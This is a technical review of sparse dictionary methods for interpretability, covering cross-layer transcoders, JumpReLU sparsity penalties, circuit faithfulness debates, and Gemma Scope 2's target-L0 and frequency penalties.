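Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents for being unable to answer, and latents for familiar people and facts suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer about someone unfamiliar, a researcher has to find out why the "unable to answer" latents were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", and looking at latents that were active in at least one prompt of a pair. This method works when the researcher already suspects what to compare. Without a hypothesis, the researcher would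 have to pick the important inactive latents out of tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues suggested looking for latents that a single ablation would switch on, but only as an idea.

### Results on the 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes on a small research model with 18 layers, 17 of which have an MLP, and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These are the figures for the largest CLT on each model:

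| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Normalised reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| L0, all layers together | 88 | 235 |
| Sparsity coefficient λ as CLT size grew | constant | increased |

The L0 values are very low per layer compared with those of single-layer SAEs. An L0 of 88 over 17 layers is about five active latents per layer, whereas an SAE on one site often uses around 100. A CLT can work with so few partly because a latent that is active at one layer also contributes to later layers.

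To test the CLT without error terms, the team replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with it at once and checked the most likely next token. This token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The team had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly with a confidence below 80%, which excludes the easiest predictions. Even so, the replacement disagrees with the model too often to stand in for it, so the graphs include error nodes.

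On the 18-layer model, a constant sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ kept L0 roughly fixed as the CLT grew, while reconstruction error fell. On Haiku, L0 rose with CLT size at constant $\lambda$, but when the team raised $\lambda$ for larger CLTs, both L0 and error fell with size. A value of $\lambda$ that works for a small CLT may therefore give too many active latents in a large one. The team aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because graphs at that level looked interpretable.

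### How much the activation function matters

Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with tanh did "modestly outperform" the alternatives they tried on the trade-off between error and L0. They suspected that other combinations could do about as well.

Later tests support both statements. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published replications of the circuit-tracing work on Neuronpedia. They trained each GPT-2 small CLT on 100 million tokens. JumpReLU performed best, ReLU was slightly worse, and TopK was also a reasonable choice. Both the ReLU and JumpReLU CLTs used a tanh penalty. On Llama 3.2 1B, all three performed similarly.

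JumpReLU was harder to tune, however, because L0 depended on the scale $c$ and the learning rate as well as on $\lambda$, the coefficient meant to control it. Doubling $c$ doubles the penalty on weak activations without changing the maximum penalty on an active latent, so a new $c$ usually requires a new $\lambda$.

Bad combinations of settings left many latents dead. The pre-act loss can reduce the number of dead latents, but Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that it can also keep useless latents alive. The share of dead latents alone is therefore a poor guide to whether the settings are right.

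They also found that it is better not to rely on the penalty alone to make a graph sparse. A finished graph can be pruned by removing the nodes with the least influence on the output. With ReLU CLTs, the best graphs of a given final size came from using CLTs five to ten times less sparse than the target and then pruning. This is an argument against raising $\lambda$ until the unpruned graph is readable.

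### Comparison with per-layer transcoders

A set of ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, can also replace a model's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from such a set with graphs from a cross-layer transcoder, using 10 million latents in each case. To measure the influence of one node on another, they made all edge weights positive, scaled each node's incoming edges to sum to one, and summed the strengths of all paths between the two nodes, where a path's strength is the product of its edge weights.

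For an analogy prompt about capital cities, the average path from input tokens to output had length 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the per-layer graph. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. For a sentence about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", it was 0.61 in the CLT graph and 0.37 in the per-layer graph. These are individual examples, but CLT graphs also did better on average over a larger set of prompts, and switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method.

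The two telephone graphs had almost equal completeness scores, 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders. This score gives partial credit for each node whose inputs come mostly from latents or tokens. Path length can explain why the completeness and replacement scores diverge. If each step loses a fifth of the influence to errors, a path of two steps keeps 64% and a path of four steps keeps 41%. A CLT, with its shorter paths, can therefore have a much better replacement score without being much more accurate at any one step.

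Training ten million latents also takes more compute in a CLT, because a CLT has about $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents. With equal training compute, Ameisen and colleagues found CLTs better on some metrics and comparable on others. In GPT-2 tests by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, CLTs generally had better replacement scores at roughly equal parameter counts, but the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

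Training a CLT takes considerable compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that it would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million latents and a billion tokens, and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million latents and 3 billion tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists only a few applications of CLTs and gives the compute required as one reason.

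### Threshold gradients and sparse kernels

Most of that computation multiplies decoder vectors by zero, because perhaps a hundred latents out of millions are active on any token. Sparse kernels are GPU routines that skip the inactive latents. Ameisen and colleagues had not implemented them, but estimated that such kernels could cut the computation for a CLT by a factor of up to about half the number of layers.

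The JumpReLU threshold gets in the way. When a latent is off but just below its threshold, the surrogate gradient still depends on how much error the latent would have removed. In a CLT, that quantity is proportional to

$$\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell} d_i^{\ell'}\cdot\left(y^{\ell'} - \hat{y}^{\ell'}\right)$$

where $d_i^{\ell'}$ is the latent's decoder vector for layer $\ell'$. A kernel that visits only active latents never computes these products. It would need a longer list that also includes the inactive latents inside the window. With a window as wide as the one in Anthropic's January recipe, that list could be very long early in training, when nearly every latent is inside.

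Ameisen and colleagues thought that the gradients from inactive latents might not matter, or that a different activation function might avoid the problem, but they had tested neither idea. Dropping these gradients would remove most of the pressure that the tanh penalty puts on high thresholds. The encoder would still receive a sparsity gradient from weakly active latents, which might be enough.

TopK fits sparse kernels more easily because the number of active latents is fixed in advance. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues note that JumpReLU can use the same data format if each token's list is padded with zeros. Google also used sparse kernels for its multi-layer JumpReLU models. According to the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper, these kernels made computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically, although the number of parameters still grew quadratically.

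### Skipped steps in a toy model

As early as 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic warned that tracing circuits through cross-layer latents would probably give a causal description different from the model's own. The capital-city prompt shows this disadvantage of the short paths in CLT graphs. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen latents at successive layers activate one another in a chain of seven steps, which the CLT replaces with latents at layer 1. This is a fair summary if the model is only repeating the same information. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two groups reinforce each other, and the CLT graph hides this interaction.

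*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that the training objective rewards such omissions. A latent that is already active at an early layer can write to later layers while adding little to the sparsity penalty, whereas a separate latent at a later layer adds a full unit. The CLT is therefore rewarded for predicting the result of a later step directly from early inputs, whether or not the model computes it that way.

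The paper demonstrates this on a hand-built network with four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 or −1. The network has to detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first MLP layer has four neurons:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad u_4 = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $v = \text{ReLU}(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4-1)$, which equals 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. The computation has two steps by construction, and the network can't produce the answer without the second-layer neuron.

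A JumpReLU CLT with 32 latents per layer was trained on all 16 possible inputs, following Anthropic's method. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly with about two active latents at the first layer and none at the second. Only eight first-layer latents were alive. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes and wrote the outputs of both layers. The other four detected pairs that did not differ. In the per-layer version, the second transcoder read $u_1$ to $u_4$, as the real neuron does.

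The shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty on the input $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = -1$, where the neurons $u_1$, $u_3$ and $v$ are all 1. A CLT with one latent for each neuron would activate three latents and incur a penalty of about $3\lambda$. A single latent can write all three values with a penalty of about $\lambda$. Its pre-activation, $a-b+c-d$, is 4 on this input and at most 2 on any other, so with a threshold of 3 the latent activates only on this input.

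The shortcut also has a drawback, though it is minor in the toy model. A latent's pre-activation is a linear function of its inputs, so its values at $(a,b) = (1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have the same sum as its values at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. If it exceeds the threshold at both of the first two points, it must also exceed it at one or both of the others. A single latent therefore cannot detect that $a$ and $b$ differ, and the CLT needs a separate latent for each combination. This is easy with four combinations, but a language model would usually have far too many. The paper acknowledges that such lookup tables may be impossible in larger problems.

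Ameisen and colleagues had described the same limit for addition, but there the CLT kept an intermediate step, so a CLT does not collapse every multi-step computation into one. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows latents for the separate numbers, then for combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9, and finally for the sum. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 also suppressed the later latents for the last digit, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

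### Objections and replies

In response to the online post, one reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the toy network give different outputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. This reader considered an unfaithful circuit a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs.

Such inputs are easy to find for the single latent above. At $a = 3$, $b = -1$, $c = 1$ and $d = 1$, its pre-activation is again 4, so it writes the same values as before, but the network now has $u_1 = 3$, $u_3 = 0$ and $v = 2$. Other latents in a trained CLT might correct part of the error, but they were not trained on inputs like this.

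Lange, a co-author of the paper, agreed that tests on unfamiliar inputs would be interesting, perhaps also in real language models. But he considered faithfulness a stronger requirement than correct predictions. If one system multiplies by repeated addition and another uses the method taught in school, both can get every answer right, but a description of how the first works would still be wrong about the second.

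Another reader pointed out that one layer is enough to compute the toy function and asked whether it matters that the CLT computes it in one. Lange replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the model solved the task, not merely reproduce the result. They disagree partly about what circuits are for. A description that generalises is enough for predicting behaviour, but not for checking whether a model really carries out an intermediate calculation.

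### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

The paper tests for the same bias in real models. On GPT-2 small, it compares a CLT with a set of per-layer transcoders, each with 10,000 latents per layer and an average L0 of about 12 to 15 per layer. In the CLT, L0 at the first layer was often more than three times as high as at later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, which were also trained jointly, L0 was similar at every layer, so the shape of the activations is unlikely to explain the CLT's higher L0 at the first layer.

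On Gemma 2 2B, they measured how much latents at each layer contributed to the most likely output token over several dozen prompts. Almost all of the contribution in the CLT graphs came from the first two layers, whereas in the per-layer graphs it built up steadily with depth. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different teams, so their training also differed.

Both results show that CLTs favour early latents, but not that they skip real steps. A CLT that correctly merged a repeated concept into one early latent would produce the same pattern. The break-even calculation also predicts more active latents at early layers, whether or not the CLT skips steps.

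In one case study, Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT software licence. Per-layer transcoder latents for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to this prediction. These latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The authors found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph suggested that the model had simply memorised the text.

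One reader thought the CLT had just missed one latent in this case. Lange replied that the loss makes such misses systematic and that more case studies were under way. The paper also concedes that the CLT could be right about this prompt and the per-layer transcoders wrong.

Per-layer transcoders can learn mechanisms that the original layer doesn't use. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder with a tanh penalty on a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. When one input, with the value 1 in three positions, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent for that input, although the layer treats it like any other. Using one latent for the whole pattern incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than using three for its parts. The effect grew with the product of the repetition rate and the sparsity pressure.

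Olah argues that an ordinary transcoder is limited in how far it can go wrong, because it has to match the model again after every step. A CLT can go further wrong, because at a late layer it can use latents that apply only one nonlinear step to match an output that the model reached through many.

Even so, when Ameisen and colleagues tested faithfulness by intervention, CLTs were not clearly worse than per-layer transcoders. They perturbed a latent in both the replacement model and the original, then compared the resulting changes in later layers. For the CLT, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 after one layer, and the similarity fell over further layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly the same similarities. They reconstructed the change more accurately after one layer, but errors then built up slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders. These results are averages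 over many perturbations, so they could miss a problem that affects only certain multi-step circuits.

In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. This is limited evidence for the graph because, with attention frozen, an intervention will almost automatically confirm a direct edge, since both use the same decoder and encoder vectors. Only effects that pass through intermediate latents test the graph.

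### Changing how the penalty counts layers

One proposed remedy, which would also save computation, is to let each latent write only to the next few layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues had tried limited windows in crosscoders and found that the loss changed fairly evenly as the window grew from one layer to all of them, so no short window gave most of the benefit. They did not measure whether shorter windows made the circuits more faithful.

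The unfaithfulness paper described it as more promising to return to the sum of the decoder lengths, so that writing to $K$ layers would count as $rK$ instead of $r\sqrt{K}$. Jakob Hansen had briefly tried this while training CLTs for Qwen3, the model family covered in BluelightAI's *Cross Layer Transcoders for the Qwen3 LLM Family*. The spread of L0 across layers hardly changed, but the decoder lengths and effective activations varied more, which made it harder to choose $c$. Hansen suggested that an additional penalty on the decoder lengths might help.

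The saturation of the tanh is a likely reason for the small effect. If the sum is inside the tanh, a strong latent still costs one unit whether it writes to one layer or to 16. In the earlier table, replacing the joined length with the sum would raise the 16-layer cost from 0.31 to 0.86 in the first row and from 0.92 to 1.00 in the second, and leave the last row unchanged. To make a strong latent pay for each layer, the penalty would need a separate tanh for every decoder vector:

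$$\lambda\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\tanh\left(c\,\|d_i^{\ell'}\|\,f_i^\ell\right)$$

A strong latent that writes to 16 layers would then incur a penalty of about 16 units, the same as 16 separate latents. That would remove the incentive to skip steps, but also the incentive to use one latent for a concept that persists through the model, and this merging is what makes CLT graphs short.

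## Target-L0 and frequency penalties in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 keeps the JumpReLU activation and the threshold gradients from 2024, but it replaces the linear L0 penalty with two terms. One steers L0 towards a number the user picks before training. The other penalises latents that are active on a large share of tokens.

### Why a linear coefficient leaves L0 open

Under a linear penalty, each threshold settles where one more activation reduces the squared error by $\lambda$ on average. How many activations reduce the error that much depends on the data. For example, if a latent overlaps with no other and $\lambda = 0.25$, its best threshold is 0.5. It is then active on 75% of tokens if its pre-activations are spread evenly between 0 and 2, but on only 50% if they are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dictionary width also affects how often a latent is active, because a latent removes less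 error when others already cover the same content.

Sweeping over $\lambda$, as in the first Gemma Scope, takes a lot of compute for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this as one of their reasons for avoiding JumpReLU in large CLTs.

### A quadratic penalty around a target

Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried an alternative in an appendix to the 2024 JumpReLU paper. With $L^\star$ as the desired number of active latents, their penalty is

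$$\lambda\left(\frac{L_0}{L^\star} - 1\right)^2$$

One more active latent changes this penalty by about $\frac{2\lambda}{L^\star}\left(\frac{L_0}{L^\star} - 1\right)$. The linear penalty always rises by $\lambda$, so it can only push $L_0$ down. The quadratic penalty's slope is zero at the target and negative below it, so an SAE with too few active latents gets a gradient that lowers its thresholds.

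They tested the quadratic penalty with $\lambda = 1$ on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. L0 ended close to each target, and fidelity at a given L0 was similar to that with the linear penalty. A rough calculation shows why L0 stayed close to the targets. At this layer, a linear penalty with a coefficient of 0.0006 gave an L0 of about 50. With a target of 50, the quadratic penalty has the same slope at an L0 of 50.75, which is 1.5% above the target.

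For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues scale the penalty differently:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\left(L_0 - L^\star\right)^2, \qquad \text{with slope} \quad \frac{4\lambda\,(L_0 - L^\star)}{L^\star}$$

| L0 | Slope of the quadratic penalty | Slope of the linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| half the target | −2λ | λ |
| at the target | 0 | λ |
| 1.25 times the target | λ | λ |
| twice the target | 4λ | λ |

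Gemma Scope 2 states that the factor $2/L^\star$ makes the penalty's slope at twice the target L0 roughly match the linear penalty's. Under the printed formula, the slope there is four times as large, and the two slopes match at 1.25 times the target. A factor of $1/(2L^\star)$ would give the match described. The discrepancy could be a misprint or a loose description, and readers can't tell which because the paper gives no value for $\lambda$. It matters mainly to anyone who reuses a coefficient from a linear-penalty run, because the sparsity pressure could be off by a factor of four.

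The penalty has no slope at the target, while the reconstruction error still favours more active latents. L0 therefore tends to settle somewhat above the target. If a borderline activation reduces the squared error by $m$, the balance point is

$$L_0 = L^\star\left(1 + \frac{m}{4\lambda}\right)$$

so a small $\lambda$ leaves a large gap. Zhuo and colleagues ran into this when they trained a CLT for Qwen3-8B-Base with the Gemma Scope 2 penalty. L0 stalled at 452, while the TopK versions they compared it with used 360. If 360 was also the JumpReLU target, L0 ended 26% too high, where the slope of the penalty is almost exactly $\lambda$.

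A larger $\lambda$ should close the gap, but they found that many latents died when L0 fell too fast, so they still needed repeated runs to tune the coefficient. In their final run, 41.2% of latents were dead, meaning inactive over roughly the last 8.2 million tokens, compared with about 3% for TopK. The JumpReLU CLT left 32.17% of the variance unexplained, while their own method left 27.07% with fewer active latents. A single JumpReLU run by a team proposing a competing method is weak evidence of how well the penalty can work at its best, but it does show that fixing a target doesn't remove the need to choose $\lambda$ well.

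### Squaring per token or per batch

With a squared penalty, unlike a linear one, averaging over the batch before applying the penalty gives a different result from averaging after. Suppose the target is 50 and a batch has two tokens, one with 20 active latents and one with 80. Their average is 50, so a penalty on the batch average is zero. If the penalty is instead applied to each token, both squared deviations are 900, and with the factor $2/L^\star$ the average penalty is $36\lambda$.

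In general, the average of the per-token squares is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(L_0 - L^\star)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[L_0] - L^\star\right)^2 + \text{Var}(L_0)$$

The variance term penalises differences in L0 between tokens, which works against JumpReLU's ability to use more latents on tokens that carry more information. The slope is $2.4\lambda$ on the token with 80 active latents and $-2.4\lambda$ on the token with 20. The term therefore raises the threshold of a latent whose pre-activation is near its threshold mostly on tokens with many active latents, and lowers the threshold if this happens mostly on tokens with few.

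The variance term can also pull the mean L0 below the target. If the standard deviation of L0 across tokens is always half the mean, the penalty alone is lowest at a mean of $0.8\,L^\star$. The reconstruction loss pushes the mean up, so a final L0 near the target may partly result from these two effects cancelling.

The evidence favors computing the penalty per token rather than from the batch-average L0. Both Google papers define the penalty for a single input $x$, and the pseudocode in the 2024 paper computes the L0 loss for each example before averaging, although it covers only the linear penalty. However, McDougall and colleagues describe the aim as a specific *expected* sparsity, which would fit a batch average better, and neither paper includes code for the quadratic version. It would therefore be worth testing both when reproducing the method.

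### How a latent's frequency gets a gradient

A latent's frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. On a batch of $N$ tokens, the estimate is

$$\hat{\omega}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} H\left(\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i\right)$$

This is the same step function that counts active latents in the L0 penalty, averaged over tokens for one latent instead of summed over latents for one token. The straight-through estimator from 2024 therefore applies without any change. Its pseudo-derivative gives

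$$\frac{\partial\hat{\omega}_i}{\partial\theta_i} \to -\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} K\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

which is minus the estimated density of pre-activations at the threshold. Any smooth penalty on $\hat{\omega}_i$ can then train $\theta_i$ through the chain rule.

$H$ has to be averaged over tokens before it is squared. On a single token $H$ is zero or one, so squaring it first would change nothing and leave the ordinary L0 penalty.

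### The 2025 experiment on frequent latents

In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to remove latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens by adding a term to the L0 penalty that is quadratic in frequency:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{\omega}_i\left(1 + \frac{\hat{\omega}_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The first part is the usual L0 penalty. The constant $\omega_0$ sets the frequency at which the second part becomes as large as the first. Differentiating with respect to $\hat{\omega}_i$ gives each latent its own effective coefficient, $\lambda(1 + 2\hat{\omega}_i/\omega_0)$. They tried two values of $\omega_0$:

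| Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Effective coefficient, ω₀ = 0.1 | Effective coefficient, ω₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02λ | 1.2λ |
| 1% | 1.2λ | 3λ |
| 10% | 3λ | 21λ |
| 50% | 11λ | 101λ |

With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the borderline activations of a latent active on half of all tokens must reduce the error eleven times as much as those of a very rare latent to keep its threshold from rising.

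Gemma Scope 2 considers the simpler penalty $\lambda\sum_i\hat{\omega}_i^2$ but predicts that it would be too lenient on rare latents. Its slope for a latent that fires 0.1% of the time is only $0.002\lambda$. Latent frequencies would then bunch around the average, with few very frequent or very rare latents.

The experiment used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained from scratch on chat data at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated the high-frequency latents and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged, especially with $\omega_0 = 0.1$. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. Frequent latents therefore accounted for only a small part of JumpReLU's lead over Gated SAEs at this layer.

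The effect on interpretability depends on how the scores are averaged. The team scored latents automatically, much as in the 2024 study. A plain average over latents showed no clear pattern, with JumpReLU SAEs of both kinds scoring slightly below Gated and TopK SAEs. But a plain average gives little weight to frequent latents, because there are so few of them. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary SAE that would score very well even though a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction and each remaining latent just detects one pair of words.

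They therefore also weighted each latent by its frequency. By this measure, almost all SAEs became less interpretable as L0 rose. The exceptions were those trained with the frequency penalty, whose scores improved beyond a certain L0. The team had no good explanation for this. Overall, SAEs with the penalty tended to score better than plain JumpReLU SAEs, although Gated SAEs seemed best at low L0.

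### The objection that the penalty is ad hoc

One reader of the update doubted that the frequent latents are a defect, since they might be basis directions for a part of the activation space that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer latents would move the dictionary further from the model's own structure, even if interpretability scores rose. The reader also asked what justifies the frequency penalty. An ordinary sparsity penalty relates to finding a short description of the activations, but there is no comparable reason for the spread of frequencies to matter.

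The penalty creates an incentive to split frequent latents. Suppose one latent is active on 30% of tokens. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, it adds $0.3 \times (1 + 3) = 1.2$ to the penalty, in units of $\lambda$. If four latents divide these tokens equally, with only one active at a time, they add $4 \times 0.075 \times 1.75 = 0.525$ in total. L0 and the reconstruction can stay the same while the penalty falls by more than half.

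*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop paper, supports part of the objection. SAEs trained from different random starting points learned different frequent latents, but these covered the same subspace. The subspace seems to be a property of the model, while the choice of individual latents within it is partly arbitrary. Removing particular frequent latents may lose little, but the dictionary still has to represent the subspace they covered.

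The team accepted much of this. Smith and colleagues had already listed as a concern that the penalty might merely split a frequent latent into several equally unreadable ones. They also had not tested the penalty on practical tasks or combined it with Matryoshka training or Anthropic's recipe. One of them replied to the reader that something pathological was plausibly happening, and that they would have checked further had they been continuing with SAE research. In the same update, the team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority, largely because simple linear probes had beaten SAE-based ones at detecting harmful requests.

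The reply to the charge of being ad hoc was that a training procedure needs no principled derivation if the evaluation measures what people care about. The reader agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores measure this. This is the experiment's weak point, because its main evidence of a benefit is the frequency-weighted score. Splitting an unreadable latent into narrower pieces might raise that score without making the model easier to understand.

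### No latents above 10% in Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues adopted the idea in modified form. The quadratic penalty around a target controls L0, and a secondary penalty acts specifically on high-frequency latents. They don't give a formula for the secondary penalty, but they describe the version they used as aggressive and report that it eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They measured this in residual-stream SAEs at several depths and model sizes, on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

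Gemma Scope 2 includes no matching SAEs trained without the frequency penalty, so the penalty's effect on reconstruction in Gemma 3 is unknown. It also does not test whether the frequent latents had split. On Gemma 3 1B, more frequent latents were still slightly harder to interpret, even with the most frequent ones gone.

The SAEs also use a Matryoshka loss, which Smith and colleagues had not tested in this combination. This loss favours broadly useful latents at the start of the dictionary, and in the finished SAEs early latents fired considerably more often than late ones. The Matryoshka loss thus pushes the frequency of early latents up, while the frequency penalty pushes it down and set its upper limit.

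### What the release contains

The release covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The smaller set of layers in the table is at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of each model's depth.

| Type | Gemma 3 models | Layers | Latents | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs | all five | every layer | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs | all five | four layers | 16K, 64K, 256K; 1M for the residual stream only | 10, 50, 150 |
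| Transcoders | all five | every layer | 16K, 256K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | all five | four layers | 16K, 64K, 256K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | all five | four layers jointly | 64K, 256K, 512K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| CLTs | 270M and 1B | all layers jointly | 256K, 512K | 50, 150 |

Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the model card for one of the ten Gemma 3 variants, gives nominal target L0 ranges of 10–20 for the small setting, 30–60 for medium and 60–150 for large. It refers users to a configuration file for the exact figure and recommends the medium setting for most purposes.

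Every entry also has a version for the instruction-tuned model. Gemma Scope 2 made these by fine-tuning the base model's finished SAE on the instruction-tuned model's responses to real user prompts. For a few SAEs and transcoders, it added a short final phase that penalised changes in the model's predictions as well as reconstruction error.

Gemma Scope 2 keeps the 2024 bandwidth but raises the coefficient $\lambda$ to its full value over 50,000 steps instead of 10,000. The longer warmup may be due to the shape of the penalty. With about half of the latents active at the start, the penalty's slope is more than $300\lambda$ for an SAE with 16,000 latents and a target L0 of 100, compared with $\lambda$ for a linear penalty. Using the full coefficient from the first steps could reduce L0 fast enough to kill many latents, as in the Qwen3 runs.

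### Starting multi-layer models from single-layer ones

The crosscoders in the release reconstruct the residual stream at four layers at once. Each latent reads from one of the four and can write to that layer and the later ones, much as a CLT latent writes to MLP outputs. Both kinds of model take a lot of compute to train from random weights, so McDougall and colleagues built them from latents they had already trained on single layers.

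Simply joining several dictionaries gave many duplicates, since a concept that persists through the model has a latent at each layer. Their solution works through the layers from the earliest to the latest:

1. Take latents from the start of a layer's dictionary, where the Matryoshka loss puts the most useful ones.
2. For each latent taken, find the most similar latent in each later layer, judged by the dot product of the early decoder direction with the later encoder direction.
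3. Skip these near-duplicates on reaching the later layers.

The combined model starts with far more active latents than it should end with, so the team uses a moving L0 target. They first set it to the sum of the L0 contributions of the chosen latents, then lower it to the final value over 50,000 steps. If the model starts with 1,300 active latents and should end with 150, a fixed target of 150 would give the penalty an initial slope of about $31\lambda$, whereas a moving target keeps the slope small as long as L0 follows it. A linear penalty would need a schedule for $\lambda$ instead, which would not directly control the resulting L0.

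In one crosscoder, the decoder directions changed during training but stayed fairly similar to their starting values. The team takes this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations of what a multi-layer model needs. It could also mean that training tends to stay near its starting point. Training a crosscoder from random weights would help distinguish these explanations.

It is not entirely clear whether the released CLTs were trained with the quadratic penalty. According to an appendix, the team typically trains multi-layer models with BatchTopK and converts them to JumpReLU afterwards, which would mean that their thresholds were never learned. But the same appendix also describes the release as including only JumpReLU SAEs, and the main text lists the quadratic penalty among the general training settings. The main text is probably the better guide to the release. The falling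 L0 target isn't evidence for either method, because it would work equally well with BatchTopK.

### Skip connections and circuit graphs

The release includes most transcoders and CLTs both with and without skip connections like those Paulo and colleagues used. In a CLT, each skip connection runs only from one layer's MLP input to the same layer's output. Skip connections reduced the unexplained variance at a given L0 in both kinds of model.

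McDougall and colleagues also compared attribution graphs for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B. They ranked the latents in each graph by influence on the output and counted how many it took to reach a given share of the total influence. CLTs needed fewer latents than per-layer transcoders, and skip connections reduced the number further for both. The published curves come from a single prompt, "The National Data Authority (N", although the team writes that it generally found the same pattern as Anthropic.

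An explanation with fewer latents isn't necessarily more complete. A skip connection carries part of the MLP's effect through a dense matrix that no latent describes, so that part of the computation needs no latents but is no easier to interpret. The objection that CLTs skip real steps applies here too, since a graph that omits a step also needs fewer nodes.

For single-layer SAEs, the results resemble those of the first Gemma Scope. Wider dictionaries and higher L0 gave better fidelity. On the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, neither had much effect on automated interpretability scores. Replacing the residual stream with SAE reconstructions again harmed the model's predictions more than replacing MLP or attention outputs, although the share of unexplained variance was similar.

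*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) independently tests open transcoders against the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active neurons on each token. At an L0 of 10 to 100, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. With a trained linear correction to their output, however, the neurons preserved the predictions of Gemma 3 4B better than the transcoders did, despite a larger reconstruction error.

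Many late-layer latents are also close copies of single neurons, with similar encoder and decoder directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 transcoders, these copies made up 5.9% of the dictionary and 57.9% of all activations for the 1B model, and 37.1% of the dictionary and 82.8% of all activations for the 27B model. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the larger share in bigger models to their having more neurons while the transcoders stay the same width. They found such copies in all three model families they tested, so the Gemma Scope 2 penalties are unlikely to be the cause.

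## Open cross-layer transcoders and the alternatives to learned thresholds

Outside Google and Anthropic, most groups that trained transcoders in 2025 and 2026 either followed Anthropic's tanh recipe or replaced learned thresholds with TopK or BatchTopK. TopK and BatchTopK are attractive mainly because they give direct control over L0, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls the lack of this control a major drawback of JumpReLU. A user can also train with BatchTopK, estimate a threshold from data afterwards, and run the finished model as a JumpReLU model, all without a straight-through estimator.

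### The transcoders that circuit-tracer loads

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that computes attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. It doesn't train transcoders, but it can load them from any training code. The available transcoders include Gemma Scope's JumpReLU set for Gemma 2 2B. The team trained the others, which are per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B.

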